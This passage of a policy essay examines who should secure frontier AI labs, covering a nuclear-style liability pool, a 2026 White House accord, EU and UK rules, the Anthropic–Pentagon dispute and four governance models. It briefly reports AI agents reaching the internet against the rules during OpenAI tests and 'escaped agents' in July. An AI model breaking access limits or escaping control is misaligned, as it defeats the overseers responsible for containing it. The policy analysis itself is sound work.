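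Nuclear power has the most developed system of shared liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators must insure each site for $500 million and contribute to a common pool after a large accident. Together these would provide about $16 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. Because every operator pays when one has an accident, each has a reason to want the others to be careful. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up their own inspectorate, whose findings affect what a plant pays for insurance.

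A similar pool for AI labs would make the industry cover some of the strangers' losses and let victims collect without waiting decades. It would not help victims of an untraced theft. Labs should also have to pass a recent test attack to get the protection, because a certificate for having the right policies would reward the companies that are best at writing them. A lab that concealed evidence should lose the protection altogether.

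### What the United States has chosen for now

The American government has so far preferred to rely on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same day he and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord, known as both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

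Under the accord, each company should have internal controls that track what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The signatories thought it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

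Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which run data centres for OpenAI and Anthropic, did not. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but there is no penalty for breaking it. Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The four layers concern what models do, and in Mascellino's account none of them requires a lab to protect its weights from spies.

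The promises may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public safety promise can count as deception. California makes a similar argument against OpenAI. The Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is well placed to bring such a case because he is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, but the administration he belongs to would rather not bring one.

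In early December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce timetables for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Each lab also picks and pays its own auditor, a weakness that the Bank of England's scheme for banks was designed to avoid. As of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor these commitments.

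The Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter on 15 October for a 120-day term, first commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Trump had appointed Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to that council in March, and both signed the accord, so the report will need some outside checking.

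The Force also has to reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". It shares its job and name with a Super Intelligence Task Force that the Justice Department launched in November to keep "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology, according to *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026).

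An industry body that polices its own members could make the accord last. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, listed self-regulation among the task force's priorities, and that its chair, Jay Clayton, may permit such a body. Clayton knows the model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the body that polices American stockbrokers. Members' fees fund that body, which can fine members or expel them from the trade. Its power comes from a federal law that requires most brokers to belong to it and from a regulator that must approve its rules. An AI body that labs could leave at will would have neither compulsory membership nor a regulator approving its rules.

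### Britain advises and the European Union compels

Britain relies mostly on advice for the AI labs' daily security. In 2023 its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), with American and other partners, published guidelines for building secure AI systems, and in January 2025 the government added a voluntary code of thirteen principles. A company can show an NCSC adviser its worst security problem without giving evidence to a regulator.

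Ministers do have stronger powers in reserve. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, they can block or undo a foreign purchase of a British AI company. They designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and in November 2025 they introduced a bill to put large ones under binding security duties. None of these measures can compel a lab in San Francisco, so Britain's approach is advisory partly because of where the labs are.

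Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act instead requires the provider of a model with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model carries that risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The security requirement applies to American labs that sell in Europe, which makes it the broadest binding duty on how they protect their weights.

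The Act requires "adequate" security, which is vague, and does not say which attackers a company must withstand. The voluntary code that accompanies the Act asks each company to name the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders and non-state hackers. A company can therefore set the standard it has to meet. It is also unclear how far the duty covers models that a company keeps for its own use, because the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market.

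The Commission is also handicapped because national security remains the job of the member states. Its officials judge whether a lab's protection is adequate, but they do not run an intelligence service that could warn the lab about a spy. The Commission can require strong security measures but knows little about the attackers, while the NCSC knows a lot about the attackers but can only recommend measures. A country that wanted both the knowledge and the power to compel would have to combine the two roles, as the American nuclear regulator does when it writes a binding threat description with the help of the intelligence agencies.

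### Whether the state can do its share

Any arrangement that gives the state a role depends on an agency able to carry it out. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. RAND estimates that a leading state hacking group may spend $10 million on one routine operation. The administration hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in. OpenAI has joined calls to increase the center's funding, which is unusual for a company that the center tests.

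CISA is much larger but shrinking. The president's 2026 budget proposed cutting it from 3,732 positions to 2,649 and reducing its funding by nearly $500 million. The government has also struggled to replace technical staff. The administration launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 with a plan to recruit about 1,000 people, but it had brought in just 10 by late May, Defense One reported.

The government's own record of keeping secrets is mixed at best. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen the background investigation records of 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. Those records included the kind of form that lab employees would have to fill in. In 2016 a CIA programmer stole many of the agency's hacking tools, and an internal review found that his unit had prioritized building such tools over securing them. The CIA learned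 of the theft when WikiLeaks published the material a year later.

In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system containing the security plans and vulnerability assessments that chemical plants had been required to submit. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken data, but told the companies to assume they might have. A register of every frontier lab's weaknesses would be a far more valuable target.

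These cases are a reason to give officials only the information they need. For example, an inspector can read a lab's security plan on the lab's premises and leave without a copy. The cases don't show that the state is worse at security than the labs, whose own failures may be unknown.

### When the protector is also an angry customer

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon (renamed the Department of War) raises a different worry, that the state might use its security role as leverage. Anthropic had put Claude on classified networks but would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

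Each side had a reasonable argument. A supplier that can veto a lawful military operation is making a decision that belongs to elected officials. But a company is entitled to decide what it sells, and the Pentagon could have bought from somebody else.

On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the company a supply-chain risk. The relevant law is meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems, and the label discourages other defence contractors from doing business with the company. Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they looked like illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

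The administration then wrote its preference into policy. Its June memorandum, NSPM-11, requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum also invites the labs into security partnerships that may include help with vetting.

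A lab can therefore lose its government protection over an unrelated dispute. The agency that sponsors its clearances is usually also a customer, and the NSA's free protective services depend on a defence contract too. If the contract ends, the lab may stop receiving classified warnings while foreign intelligence services continue to target it. That would benefit other countries at the American public's expense, whichever side was right about autonomous weapons.

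Congress could separate the security help a lab receives from the terms on which it sells its products. A statute could make a lab eligible for clearances, vetting and warnings based on what its models can do, name a civilian sponsor, and forbid agencies to withdraw that help over the lab's sales terms. The law should also set public criteria for any order against a lab, even where the evidence has to stay secret.

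Appeals have already been somewhat useful. Anthropic got a ruling four weeks after the February announcement, but it had to negotiate in June, when the Commerce Department restricted two of its models under an export law that mostly excludes court review. Even four weeks is a long time if customers are leaving, and judges often defer to the executive on national security, as the split between the two courts suggests. A right to a hearing within days, before a judge with access to the secret evidence, would be more useful than a general right to sue.

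Congressional oversight is stronger when members use their control of money. In August, members began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its findings, and in November it still had not resumed. A requirement to publish, with part of a budget depending on it, would be harder to ignore than their questions.

Written safeguards can fail when an administration is determined to get round them, but a statute would still put limits on powers that the government is already using. In 2026, officials cut off a company, halted two models and reportedly stopped a line of research, with hardly any rules made for the purpose. These events weigh against the conclusion, sometimes drawn by people who fear political leverage, that the state should stay out.

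### Four ways to organise the whole

People who have considered how to divide responsibility overall mostly favour one of four models. They disagree more about who should be in charge than about what work needs doing.

| Model | Who leads | Who runs the labs' security | Main attraction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-led | The labs | The labs, with public advice | Speed | Too little spending against states |
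| Formal partnership | Labs and agencies, by written agreement | The labs, with cleared help and outside tests | Uses what each side knows | Blurred authority |
| Allied project | A partnership of allied governments and companies | The state | One well-guarded site with shared costs | One target, open to spies from several countries |
| State control | The government | The state | Full use of state power | Lost talent and unchecked power |

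In *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington* (2026), Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that companies should lead. The main evidence is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for sharing Mythos Preview with partners, who had asked for strict confidentiality because they feared helping attackers. By May Anthropic had decided that silence was the greater risk and let them share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public. Tews argues that a federal agency would still have been drafting comments, and that government should follow closely behind companies, turn proven practice into standards and set minimum requirements.

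The argument about speed is right for disconnecting a server or repairing a flaw. It is much weaker for defences that take years to build, or for a foreign spy whom only an intelligence agency could recognise. Around the time Tews published, on 28 May 2026, an OpenAI team first noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules, and the company let the tests go on. It is hard to blame that decision on slow officials. Tews also accepts minimum requirements, so the main difference from the next model is how high to set them.

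Gekker and colleagues, from RAND, the security company Irregular and elsewhere, want labs and agencies to form a formal partnership and agree beforehand who decides what. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a 2024 paper by the historian Philip Zelikow and three co-authors, starts from the government's duty of defence. It argues that a company can't judge the worst a hostile state might do with a powerful model, so the national security agencies should assess it with the labs and prepare defences with allies. The two groups are not entirely independent, since one of Zelikow's co-authors, Jason Matheny, was running RAND at the time. Another, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, invests in AI.

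A partnership is the best fit, because the labs know their systems and the state knows the attackers. But it can decay into regular meetings where nobody is responsible for anything, and a lab that relies on an agency's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. An agreement between only labs and agencies would also leave out the cloud providers, which own the machines. According to the Cairo Review, public reports suggest that Amazon's cloud business warned officials about the flaw in Fable 5 in June.

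Haydn Belfield, a British researcher on AI governance, proposed in 2025 that the United States and its allies train the largest models together in a public-private partnership, with the state running security. Such a project could be more legitimate than one company or one country acting alone, and governments could afford defences that shareholders won't fund. Allies would also have less reason to build poorly secured rival models.

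A shared project, however, can be infiltrated through any of its partners. Klaus Fuchs, who gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, joined the Manhattan Project as a member of the British team. Commercial rivals would also have to pool the methods they now hide from one another. In June the American government treated British testers as foreigners who should be kept away from two models, and its attitude would have to change a great deal before it shared its best models.

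Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, made the best-known argument for state control in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner wrote that no start-up can hold off Chinese intelligence and that no private chief executive should command a technology that could decide a war. In Aschenbrenner's view, elected leaders, courts and a military chain of command are imperfect checks, but they have been tested for centuries. Aschenbrenner predicted that a government project would begin by 2027 or 2028, with the labs joining more or less voluntarily and the leading researchers moving to a secure site.

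The case for a government takeover of AI labs is strongest on security against top states and weakest on the rest of a lab's work. Many of the researchers are foreign citizens, and many others would leave. Seizing the companies would also be slow and costly. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners. The checks that Aschenbrenner trusts would have to work on a project that is mostly secret. The Cairo Review notes that even China, which could take over a lab far more easily, prefers to steer its companies, because a nationalised lab might lose its best people and fall behind.

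The Cairo Review expects the United States to increase its control over AI labs gradually, without taking ownership. The government would first demand to see what the labs are building, then require its permission for some training and releases, then bind the labs to it through classified work and secure facilities. Four events could speed this up: a model with an alarming new ability, a major advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the labs' models, or a Chinese breakthrough. The likely result resembles the defence industry, with private owners, security-cleared staff and government priority in a crisis.

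That forecast seems right about the direction, and three of the four events have at least partly happened. Mythos had the alarming ability, the military already uses frontier models, and in July officials learned about escaped agents from public announcements. Each new crisis then adds a hastily improvised power, usually with no expiry date or way to appeal. A formal partnership, written into law between crises, is the model most likely to stop that drift at a point Congress has chosen.
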